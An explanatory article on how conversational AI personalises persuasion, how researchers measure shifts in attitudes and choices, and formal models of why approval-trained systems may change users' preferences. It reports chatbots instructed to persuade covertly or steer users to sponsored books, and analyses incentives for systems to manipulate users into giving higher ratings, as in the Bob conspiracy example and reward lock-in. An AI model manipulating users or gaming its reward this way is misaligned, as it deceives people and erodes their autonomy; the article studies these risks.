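# Personalised persuasion by conversational AI and its effect on users' preferences

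## What personalised persuasion by a conversational system is

Personalised persuasion by a conversational system is the attempt to change what a person believes, wants or does through a dialogue that depends on information about that person. The information may come from a stored profile, earlier conversations or the current one. The systems are chatbots that run on language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Many developers train their chatbots on users' approval, which raises the further concern that a system could come to shape the wishes it ought to serve.

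In a survey experiment reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots argued with participants about two American policies. One was whether immigrants without legal status should pay in-state tuition, the reduced fee that state colleges charge residents. In one conversation, a chatbot assigned to win support for this policy began by asking what the participant thought. The participant was undecided, sympathetic to the immigrants but worried that the policy could raise college costs elsewhere. The chatbot addressed that worry by saying that studies from California and Texas showed such policies raise enrolment without raising overall costs much. It added that many of these students had lived in the state for years while their families paid local taxes. The participant called this a fair point about children who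 had grown up there, but worried that more recent arrivals might take places from citizens. The chatbot changed its argument in response, saying that most states with such policies require one to three years of residence, and often attendance at a local high school, so newcomers would not qualify. It then asked whether that eased the worry or whether there was another angle to explore.

### Persuasion, manipulation, attitudes and preferences

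Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which offers reasons that people can examine and reject, from manipulation, which skips that process. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, the opposite of rational persuasion. This wider use of "persuasion" suits the experimental evidence better, because measuring how much people changed shows that they were persuaded but not whether honest reasons persuaded them.

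The tuition conversation shows how small the difference between persuasion and deception can be. The residence requirement is a reason that the participant could check. But if the chatbot had invented the studies from California and Texas, the same sentences would have worked by deception. The chatbot's opening message also did not mention its assignment. Chen and colleagues explicitly told the chatbot, in one of the two sets of instructions they used, not to reveal that it aimed to persuade.

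Concealment of this sort is one of four elements of manipulation that Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) draw from the literature in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They call it covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The others are incentive (whether influencing people raises the reward a system receives in training), intent (whether something like planning connects the behaviour to an objective) and harm. Not every definition includes all four, and each element has its own problems. Intent is hard to establish without seeing the model's inner workings. Requiring harm excludes cases that many people would still call manipulative. For example, a government that changes the default on organ-donor forms may recruit more donors, which is arguably a good result, but it does so by relying on people's inertia.

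A definition based on the means of influence avoids some of this, since a reader can search a transcript for false claims and hidden aims. But it leaves the status of emotional appeals unclear. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives emotional framing as an example of influence that bypasses the merits of an argument, but Carroll and colleagues note that a broad definition of manipulation might include a harmless story because it plays on feelings.

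Persuasion can change a person's attitudes or preferences. An attitude is how far a person agrees with a statement or favours a thing. Chen and colleagues measured one by asking participants to rate their agreement with the tuition policy on a five-point scale. A preference is a ranking of options, which shows in what people choose or say they would choose. An attitude can change while a preference stays the same. For example, someone might come to like the tuition policy more but still prefer lower fees for everyone if the state could afford only one of them.

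Elections supply cleaner cases of preference. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and asked participants whom they would vote for if the election took place that day. Poland elects its president in up to two rounds, so the researchers could ask about a run-off between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki as well. A voter whose favourite was a third candidate still had to rank those two. (The same researchers also use "candidate preference" for a score from 0 to 100 that records how strongly a person leans towards one candidate over another. It mixes the direction of the ranking with its strength.)

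### How a language model fits its words to one person

Before writing each message, a language model receives a text containing the developer's instructions (the system prompt, which users usually cannot see) and the conversation so far. The message depends on all of this text, so adding facts about a person to it is enough to make the model address that person differently from others, without retraining. These facts can enter the text in three ways.

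A profile is information that somebody collected before the conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of relationship advice, built its profiles from a survey of participants' demographics, personality, life events and hobbies, which took a median of 26 minutes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model then rewrote the answers as a plain description, in which the scale "need for cognition" might become "likes mental challenges". The researchers put the description into the system prompt, with instructions that the chatbot use only details relevant to the question, never state that it had the survey, and personalise its answers subtly. For example, it should recommend the library to a user who likes quiet places as a good, quiet spot to study, without saying that it knows the user's tastes.

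Lin and colleagues used a shorter profile. It listed the candidate the participant meant to vote for, the 0-to-100 leaning score, the participant's stated chance of voting and a topic they cared about. The participant's written reasons served as the first message. The chatbots' use of the profile was sometimes obvious. In the Polish experiment, one chatbot arguing for Nawrocki told a voter that "your 89/100 chance of voting" proved how well the voter understood the importance of the choice.

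Commercial chatbots offer the same route. Akbulut and colleagues mention "custom instructions" in OpenAI's ChatGPT and "personal context" in Gemini. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that users of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can enter their occupation, interests or values, and that both products store memories about their users.

The second route is memory, which uses what the user said in earlier conversations. Akbulut and colleagues gave another group of participants a chatbot of this kind for five daily sessions of 15 to 20 minutes. At the end of each day, a model summarised the sessions so far, and the researchers added the summary to the next day's prompt. By the fifth day, the chatbot had a summary of four conversations on subjects such as personal boundaries and old hurts. The profile and memory routes both add text to a prompt, but they differ in how people come to give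 the information. People who fill in a survey know that somebody is collecting their answers, whereas people who tell a chatbot about a quarrel probably just want help with it, and the detail may then come up again in a conversation about something else.

In-conversation adaptation needs no stored data, because the model generates each message from the conversation so far, including the user's latest message. In the tuition conversation, the chatbot's instructions named the policy and the side to argue but contained nothing about the participant, although the side was always the opposite of the participant's survey answer. The survey allowed no neutral answer, so even undecided participants had to pick a side. Chen and colleagues use the term "tailored messages" for replies in which a chatbot responds to the specific claims in the user's last turn and adjusts its argument to them.

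A chatbot can also ask for personal details to use in its arguments. In another of their conversations, the chatbot was arguing against a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and started without a profile of the participant. It asked for the participant's state, household, working hours and wage. Within a few turns it had learned that the participant was a single parent of four in Birmingham, Alabama, who worked about sixty hours a week, and it began to build its case around those facts.

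Because the routes combine easily, a "personalised" condition can mean different things in different experiments, and comparisons between them need care. In their Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues left the profile out of the non-personalised prompt and also instructed the chatbot not to adapt. It had to acknowledge each message briefly and return to reasons that would suit anybody, so the comparison tests profile and adaptation together. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a large British study with authors from the government's AI Security Institute, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) withheld only the information they had gathered beforehand. Their non-personalised chatbots could still respond to whatever participants said, so the comparison tests only the effect of the profile.

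Developers can also train a model on data about users. Hackenburg and colleagues trained on conversations paired with each participant's attitude, a written explanation of it and nine items of demographic and political information. This training can teach a model how to use such details in general, but the system still needs a new user's details to tailor its messages to that person.

### Replies and ratings

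"User feedback" can mean a reply or a rating. A reply is what the user says back during a conversation, and the system answers it at once. "That is a fair point" was a reply, as was the worry about recent arrivals that came with it. They changed the chatbot's next message but not the underlying model. A rating is a signal of approval, such as a thumbs-up, that goes to the developer. It ordinarily doesn't affect the rest of the conversation, but months later it may help to change the chatbot for everyone.

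Developers usually use ratings to change a chatbot by first training a second model, called a reward model. Suppose people have compared many thousands of pairs of answers, each pair to the same question, and marked the answer they liked better. The developer uses these choices to train the reward model, which takes in a conversation and a possible answer and outputs a single number, or score. Training adjusts the model until the answers people preferred tend to score higher. In the standard version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that raters will split evenly, and if one answer leads by one point, it predicts that about 73 per cent will favour that answer. With thumbs-up data, the reward model can instead estimate the chance that an answer will get a thumbs-up.

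The chatbot then writes more answers than the raters could read, so the reward model scores them instead. An algorithm uses these scores to adjust the chatbot's internal settings so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because a chatbot trained hard for high scores may produce odd answers that the reward model overrates. They then release the adjusted chatbot to all users, including those who never rated anything. This training combines many people's approval into one general tendency, so the chatbot can adapt to an individual only through the text it receives.

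A reward model can predict outcomes other than approval, and it can steer a chatbot by selecting its messages, without changing the chatbot itself. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how far a person's belief would shift. At each turn, their system drafted at least twelve possible messages and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. They designed this system to persuade, whereas developers who train on ratings aim to satisfy users. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could also earn approval by manipulating the people who give it, without any designer intending this. Formal work on influence incentives sets out when training would favour such behaviour.

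### Broadcast, microtargeted and conversational persuasion

Older forms of mass persuasion use fixed messages, which cannot adapt to a person's replies. A broadcast text or video is the same for everyone, like the 30-to-60-second advocacy video that Chen and colleagues showed to some of their participants. In microtargeting, a campaign uses data about small groups or individuals to choose or write messages for them. Some researchers, including Hackenburg and colleagues, also use "microtargeting" to describe chatbots that tailor their arguments. The narrower sense is worth keeping because it separates fixed messages, however well tailored, from systems that can respond to the user.

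| Form | What the persuader knows | When it learns it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | The general make-up of the audience | Before the message goes out | Ignore or reject the message, or argue with it elsewhere; it stays the same |
| Microtargeted | Data about the person or their group, such as age or politics | Before the message goes out | The same, and perhaps notice the targeting |
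| Conversational | Whatever the person says, plus any profile or memory | Beforehand if it has stored data, and again with every reply | Object, ask for evidence, mislead the system, change the subject or leave |

In a conversation, a person can raise an objection that an advertisement would ignore, but doing so also shows the system what to address next. The participant in the tuition conversation heard about residence rules only after mentioning recent arrivals. Only experiments can settle whether this exchange moves people further than a fixed message does, and whether a profile or a memory makes the system more persuasive.

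Whether tailoring makes conversational systems more persuasive is a separate question from whether these systems change the preferences that their developers train them to satisfy. A chatbot could be no more persuasive for knowing its user and still, over months of agreeable conversation, change what that user wants.

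## How changes in attitudes and preferences are measured

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants mark on a scale how far they agree with a statement, talk with a chatbot and then mark the scale again. In their British study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues asked each participant three questions about one issue, with answers from 0 to 100. Participants also explained their view in writing. The treatment group then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a chatbot that argued for one side, and answered the same questions again as soon as it ended. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

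A person's two answers can differ for reasons other than the chatbot, such as a careless first click or the thinking prompted by writing out an explanation. Studies can account for this by randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or to join a control group. The groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so the control group shows where answers would have ended up without the chatbot. Suppose average agreement goes from 50 to 60 in the treatment group and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The effect is 60 minus 52, or 8 percentage points (pp). That average could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in five moved by 40 and the rest did not change.

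The comparison is fair only if participants stay in the study. If those who dislike being argued with leave partway through, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it was. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants after assigning them to conditions, and found some evidence that the losses differed between conditions. They repeated the analysis using each missing participant's first answer as their final one, which assumes the conversation did not change their view, and the main results held.

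In tests of personalisation, one group talks to a persuasive chatbot that personalises its messages and the other talks to one that doesn't. The result is the difference between the two chatbots' persuasion effects, which can be much smaller than either effect.

### How many people a small effect requires

Suppose that answers on the 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, which means that roughly two thirds of people lie within 25 points of the average. With n people in each group, the difference between the two group averages varies by chance, with a standard error of 25 × √(2/n). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which chance alone produces about one time in twenty. They also want a good chance of passing that threshold when the effect is real, and the usual target is 80 per cent (known as 80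 per cent power). This requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. For a difference of 0.5 pp,

0.5 = 2.8 × 25 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × (2.8 × 25 / 0.5)² ≈ 39,000 people in each group.

Adjusting for people's first answers on the scale reduces the number of people needed in each group. If first and last answers correlate at 0.8, the first accounts for 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variation in the last. The adjustment leaves the other 36 per cent, so the number needed falls in proportion, to about 14,000 per group.

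Detecting a large effect takes far fewer people, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect. An effect of 8 pp takes only about 150 people per group, even without the adjustment. In the British study, chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 pp, whereas the pooled gain from personalisation was 0.43 pp. A study with 150 people per group can therefore detect that a chatbot persuades, but it has almost no chance of detecting whether personalisation makes the chatbot more persuasive.

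Some studies are about that size. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons between language models and human persuaders. The two smallest, both from one study of OpenAI's GPT-4, had 300 participants each, and one gave the model personal information. That study used a five-point scale, but the same arithmetic applies because it depends only on the size of the effect relative to the spread of answers.

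In a trial of personalisation with 300 people in two equal groups and the same helpful first answer, a result would be significant only if the groups differed by at least 3.4 pp. If the true benefit were 0.5 pp, this would happen about 6 per cent of the time, and the estimated effect would then be at least 6.8 times the size of the true one. About one in five of these significant results would wrongly suggest that personalisation reduces persuasion. A null result would be hardly more informative, since the trial could easily miss a benefit of 2 or 3 pp. Small positive trials are also more likely to be published than small null ones. One test by Hölbling and colleagues suggested that small studies in their sample differed from large ones, but a second test did not suggest that any studies were missing.

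### Impressions, attitudes and choices

Researchers use "persuasiveness" for how convincing a message seems, how far it moves attitudes and what people do after receiving it. The first is the easiest to collect, because people only have to read a message and rate how effective it is. Hölbling and colleagues warn that these ratings, called perceived message effectiveness, may overstate real persuasion, because people give answers that look good or only imagine how they would react. But two of their twelve comparisons relied on such ratings, which they counted as measures of attitude. Of the other ten, eight measured attitudes, one measured intentions and one measured behaviour.

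People can also report how far they think a conversation influenced them. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) asked participants who had talked with an AI about Joe Biden and Donald Trump how far they felt the conversation had influenced their leaning towards either man. The control group had no such conversation and could not answer, so there is no baseline to compare the answers with. People may also fail to notice an influence, or credit the chatbot for a view they already held.

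Attitude scales do not require people to give anything up. A person can rate two books equally, but choosing one means forgoing the other. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) asked participants to choose an eBook from a real catalogue with the help of a chatbot. In some conditions, the chatbot had hidden instructions to steer them towards sponsored titles, and the share of participants who chose one measures how well this worked. A choice shows which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. Willingness to pay, the most a person would spend on something, expresses that strength as an amount of money, but it also depends on how much money the person has. Donations and signatures require people to give money or personal details for a cause, so even those who agree out of politeness have to give something up.

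Measures of preference can disagree even without any attempt at persuasion. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decision research showing that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In a well-known case, people choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet ask a higher price to sell the unlikely one. If a chatbot changes a user's ratings but not their choices, its influence may have been shallow, or the two questions may not have measured quite the same thing.

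Observed choices are not a perfect guide to preferences either. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a formal proof that, without further assumptions, behaviour cannot reveal both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it. For example, someone who buys a sponsored book may have wanted it most, or may have been too tired to keep looking.

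### Petitions and donations

The best evidence on how attitudes relate to actions comes from two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. They then talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling or fluoride, so the comparison removes any effect of simply chatting with a machine.

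After rating their support again, participants could sign the petition on a separate website. They had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second figure means about twenty extra signatures per hundred participants, so it isn't comparable with a 20-point shift on an attitude scale.

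The effects were smaller when money was involved. In the first experiment, the conversation led participants to give the organisation an average of 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. They could also raise money for it by clicking a screen up to a hundred times, at 3p a click. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, but this result was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded. In the second experiment, participants decided where to send 25p, and the conversation made them 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose the petition's organisation. Average support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations in that experiment, a modest change compared with the rise in signing.

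The researchers then tested whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 persuasive conditions, which combined five models with three kinds of conversation. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. In the second experiment, a prompt that told the model to supply facts about the issue had one of the largest effects on attitudes but the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 percentage points. The prompt that let the model mix all the strategies had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 percentage points.

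Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues explain this with a distinction from political science between persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing minds, and mobilisation, which gets people to act on views they already hold. In an exploratory analysis, the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on signing among people who did. If this explanation is right, studies that measure only attitudes could misidentify the systems most able to influence behaviour.

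The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. They compare conditions, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed. They also rest on 15 and 8 data points, so the true correlations could be as high as about 0.5 and 0.8. The result for the factual prompt is more convincing, because it held in both experiments and the researchers had committed to the analysis before the second. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports a similar mismatch. In one comparison, telling a model to manipulate people increased how often their beliefs grew stronger (a ratio of 4.76, where 1 means no difference). The ratio for what they would do in principle was only 1.20, and its margin of error included 1.

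Both petition experiments took place in paid surveys, where people had a reason to keep talking, and signing takes fairly little effort. Measuring actions also makes small differences harder to detect. When about half of people sign, a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, twice the figure in the earlier calculation. A trial of whether personalisation adds 0.5 percentage points to signing would then need about 157,000 people per group. Earlier support for the cause would help to predict who signs, but researchers can't take a baseline measurement of signing itself, because nobody can sign the petition beforehand.

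### A new belief or a new preference

Choices depend on both what people believe and what they want. Franklin and colleagues distinguish these as mental states that represent how the world is and mental states that aim to change it. A chatbot can alter a person's answer by changing either their beliefs or what they want.

A voter might value the rise in student enrolment under the in-state tuition policy at +10 and a rise in costs for other students at −20. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that costs will rise, the policy is worth 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2 to her, and she opposes it. If a chatbot convinces her that the chance is only 20 per cent, the policy is worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, and she supports it, although she cares about enrolment and costs as much as before. If the chatbot instead persuades her to care half as much about costs but leaves her estimate at 60 per cent, the policy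 is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4, and she also supports it.

An attitude scale or a vote would record a change of mind in both cases, because her ranking of the policy against the status quo reversed each time. But only the second chatbot changed how she weighs the consequences. The worry that AI systems change what people want is mainly about this kind of change, though a change in belief can still do harm if the new belief is false.

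A study can separate changes in preferences from changes in beliefs by asking about beliefs directly, or by fixing the facts in the question ("Suppose costs did rise by 5 per cent. Would you still support the policy?"). Researchers can also correct a chatbot's false claims afterwards and check whether the person's answer returns to what it was before. Kanwal and Tran mention earlier research in which they corrected students' mistaken folk theories and found that the students' educational preferences changed too. They therefore propose that an AI system should at least not add to the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend.

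Much of the attitude change in political experiments probably comes from changes in beliefs. In the petition experiments, conditions in which participants reported learning more also tended to have larger effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. Reported learning had no such relation to signing. Participants' reports do not establish that what they learned was true or that it changed their attitudes, but they are consistent with the chatbots changing people's view of the facts more than their values.

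### What the person would have wanted anyway

People's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as age, hunger, money troubles and approaching deadlines. To tell whether a system changed what somebody wants, researchers have to compare the person's present preferences with those they would have had without it, which nobody can observe. In a randomised trial, researchers estimate these unobserved preferences from a control group. They usually have no such group when a chatbot is already in general use, and people who avoid it may differ from its users in many other ways.

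Kanwal and Tran give this comparison a mathematical form:

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] )

The divergence Δ(t) is the distance between the preferences we expect a person to have at time t with the system and those we would expect under a baseline. Here θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, π for the system's way of behaving, and π₀ for the baseline, which is either another way of behaving or the system's absence. E is the expected value, an average over the different ways events could unfold, and d is a measure of distance.

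Suppose a recommender system affects someone's taste for long articles, which starts at 60 on a 100-point scale. Over three months, their score would have drifted to 59, 58 and 57 without the system, but with it the score falls to 57, 54 and 51. The gap between the two grows from 2 points to 4 and then 6. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 9-point fall to the system, although 3 of those points would have been lost without it.

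Kanwal and Tran propose two limits on a system's influence. The sum of the divergences from the baseline over time must stay within a budget, and the divergence at each step must stay below a maximum. In their example, the divergences total 12 and the largest is 6. As written, the second limit caps the distance from the baseline, which a system could cover slowly or all at once, so it does not cap the speed of change as they say it does.

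The formula compares averages, so it can also miss influence that runs in opposite directions. If a system were equally likely to push a person 20 points towards either of two parties, the expected preference would not change and the divergence would be zero. Comparing the means of two groups in a trial has the same weakness.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Some formal models use a system that takes no action as the baseline, while Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational chatbot the right comparison may be a human tutor. A student who comes to love algebra through a chatbot might diverge a long way from the no-action baseline but hardly at all from the tutor baseline. A large divergence is not necessarily bad. Franklin and colleagues argue that judging a change also requires knowing which preferences people want to have and how they are willing to acquire them.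 The student might welcome a taste for algebra that came from practice but resent one that came from hidden pressure.

Preferences cannot be observed directly, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people choose when they face the same decision. A trial could randomly assign people to use a system for some months or not to use it, then offer both groups the same set of options.

### When people know that their choices train an AI

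Choices are a worse guide to preferences when people make them partly to teach a machine. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, using the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, and one randomly chosen round determined a small bonus. The researchers told about half of the 213 participants that their responses would train an AI that they would face in a later session. Compared with the control group, these participants rejected more offers of $3 or less, and so gave up money. In a second experiment, people also rejected more of these low offers when they knew that only other people would face the AI they were training.

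The same researchers reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Participants who had trained an AI later played again, knowing that their responses would no longer train one. They still played differently from people who had never trained an AI, which the researchers interpret as a habit. The participants' motives are less clear. In the Washington University in St. Louis article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool said that participants might not have been thinking about the future at all and may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

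Most people may not pay enough attention for this to happen. In one experiment in *Opting In?* (2026), also by Treiman, Ho and Kool, most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI but did not read how it would use them. They behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. Participants chose whether to read it, so part of the difference may reflect the sort of person who reads such notices.

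Chatbot ratings can serve the same two purposes, although participants in these experiments did not rate chatbots. A user may give an answer a thumbs-down because they disliked it, or because they thought the system should not say such things to other people, even though they liked the answer well enough themselves. A developer who treats every rating as a record of what that user wanted will misread some of them.

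## Theory: why a system trained on approval may change what its users want

A rating records what a user thinks when giving it, and by then the system may already have changed what the user thinks. Developers who train on ratings nevertheless treat them as evidence of wishes that exist independently of the system. If a system can alter those wishes, it can raise its score either by giving people more of what they want or by leading them to want something easier to supply. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. The model identifies the objectives for which changing users' wishes would be the best way to score well, but it cannot show whether any particular chatbot changes its users.

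### A model in which people can change

Researchers usually describe this kind of training with a Markov decision process, which has four parts. S is the set of possible situations, and A is the set of actions open to the system. T gives the probability of each next situation, given the present situation and the system's action. R is the reward function, which assigns a number to every step. For a chatbot, a step might be one reply. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a certain number of steps, called the horizon (H).

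In this standard framework R never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process is

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩

Here Θ is the set of possible states of mind, called cognitive states, and Rθ gives the ratings of a person in state θ. The transition rule now includes the person's state of mind, so T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next situation and state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action. The same person can therefore rate the same reply differently at different times, and the system's present action can affect the state of mind in which the person gives later ratings.

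A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects a person's ratings, because a reward model trained on those ratings cannot separate these influences. A chatbot would therefore change a voter's cognitive state, θ, whether it misled her about college costs or made her care less about them. Carroll and colleagues accept that this definition can seem odd, since someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants an assistant to serve it, and few people would call that a change of preference. But they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate moods and mistakes from a person's "true" preferences, even with better methods.

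As the baseline for judging influence, Carroll and colleagues use a policy π₀ that always does nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it changes the probabilities of the paths that the person's state of mind could take, compared with having no system.

The word "every" makes the test strict, because a single optimal policy that leaves the person on their natural course is enough to rule out an incentive. The test is loose in other respects. It compares whole distributions, so it detects influence that pushes people in opposite directions, which a comparison of averages would miss. But it counts any change, however small, whether welcome or harmful. It also counts side effects. For example, an objective that rewarded a system purely for acting at random would create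 an influence incentive if random behaviour happened to change people's tastes, even though no reward depended on those tastes.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy content to a man named Bob. He becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if the system shows it, and returns to his original outlook if the system does nothing. His ratings depend on his outlook at the time.

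| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Altered Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the objective is the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

Σ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1

Bob still has his original preferences at the first push, so it earns a reward of −100. By every later push his preferences have changed, so each one earns 100. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2), while doing nothing earns 10H.

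| Horizon | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

From three steps on, constant influence is the best policy, and no mixture of the two actions beats it.

The result does not depend on the exact numbers Carroll and colleagues chose. Let c be the reward lost on the first push, g the reward from each later push, n the reward per step from inaction, and H the number of steps in the horizon. Constant influence earns more than constant inaction when −c + g(H − 1) > nH. If g is larger than n, that means H > (c + g) / (g − n). If each later push earned only 20, influence would earn more once the horizon exceeded 12 steps. If each earned less than 10, it would never earn more. In the long run, the outcome depends on whether the altered Bob gives higher ratings per step than the original Bob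 did. The initial loss only determines how long the system needs to recover it.

Two contested assumptions underlie the argument that, if the ratings are right, converting Bob is good for him because many satisfied moments outweigh one bad one. The first is that a person's welfare is the sum of its moments, and the second is that a rating of 100 means the same from either outlook. Carroll and colleagues illustrate a consequence of the second assumption with a different pair of outlooks. In one, the person gives inaction 5 and influence 0. In the other, which influence leads to, the person gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both outlooks favour inaction by 5 points. Yet over three steps inaction earns the system 15, whereas influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because influence makes the person rate both options more generously.

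### Whose judgement should count

Final reward scores every step by the person's outlook at the end. This is appealing because people often understand what they want better in retrospect, but the system can influence that final outlook. Even with a horizon of one step, showing Bob conspiracy content earns 100, because he is already a believer by the time he rates it and his original objection is not counted. Doing nothing earns 10. Over three steps, the totals are 300 and 30.

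Initial reward scores every step by the outlook the person started with. This works well for the original Bob, since inaction earns 10 a step and influence loses 100. But if the developer measures Bob's preferences after he has become a believer, every push earns 100. The system then keeps pushing, although Bob would recover if it left him alone. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Bob recovered by chance, the system's best policy would be to convert him again. Retraining on fresh ratings may not help, because a believer would repeat that he wants the content. Carroll and colleagues also describe a more ordinary case, in which a therapy chatbot learns what a user endorses at the outset and keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the user might have come to question. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern about personalisation, because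 an assistant that aims at the preferences it currently infers does not allow for later changes in the user or in society.

Optimising for initial reward can also drive a person away from the outlook used as the standard. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would come to hate the life. Judged by his original ambition, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate every step at −10.

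Existing training methods resemble these objectives only roughly. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems that plan for long-run clicks, and final reward to a chatbot trained on one rating at the end of each conversation. How standard chatbot training fits depends on what counts as a step. If each fragment of text is a step, it resembles final reward, because the rater judges the reply only after reading all of it. If a step is a whole reply, the training optimises only one step ahead.

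These matches assume that the conversation reveals enough for the system to distinguish users' states of mind. Where it does not, the reward model combines the judgments of many people in many moods into a single standard that nobody chose. Some ratings also come from people who took no part in the conversations they rate. The direct incentive is then to sway those raters, and any effect on users is indirect. When the ratings are thumbs-up data from users, the system can influence the same people who rate it.

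Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each. In the table, Bob starts with his original outlook.

| Objective | How it scores the system | Best policy for Bob | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's outlook at that step | Influence, if the horizon exceeds two steps | Often rewards changing people so that they give higher ratings |
| Final reward | Every step by the outlook at the end | Influence, even over one step | Ignores all earlier objections, so it gives the system a free hand |
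| Initial reward | Every step by the outlook at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in that outlook, push people away from it or leave them unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the outlooks the person might have had by then without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on improving on those outlooks, and can still reward influence, as with Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the person's outlook on its natural course | Do nothing | Rules out helpful change and may permit little except inaction |
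| Myopic reward | Each step by the current outlook, ignoring the future | Do nothing | Can still reward quick influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one outlook that the designers treat as correct | Depends on the outlook they choose | Somebody has to choose, and the best policy may still push people away from the chosen outlook |
| ParetoUD | Accepts only policies that every reachable outlook rates at least as highly as inaction, then drops any that another accepted policy improves on at no outlook's expense | Do nothing | Often accepts nothing except inaction |

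Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows some influence. Its name combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". In another example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Staying undecided is the worst outcome under every outlook that Taylor could reach, so the system may encourage either career. Bob's two outlooks conflict on everything, so the system can only leave him alone. Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings too.

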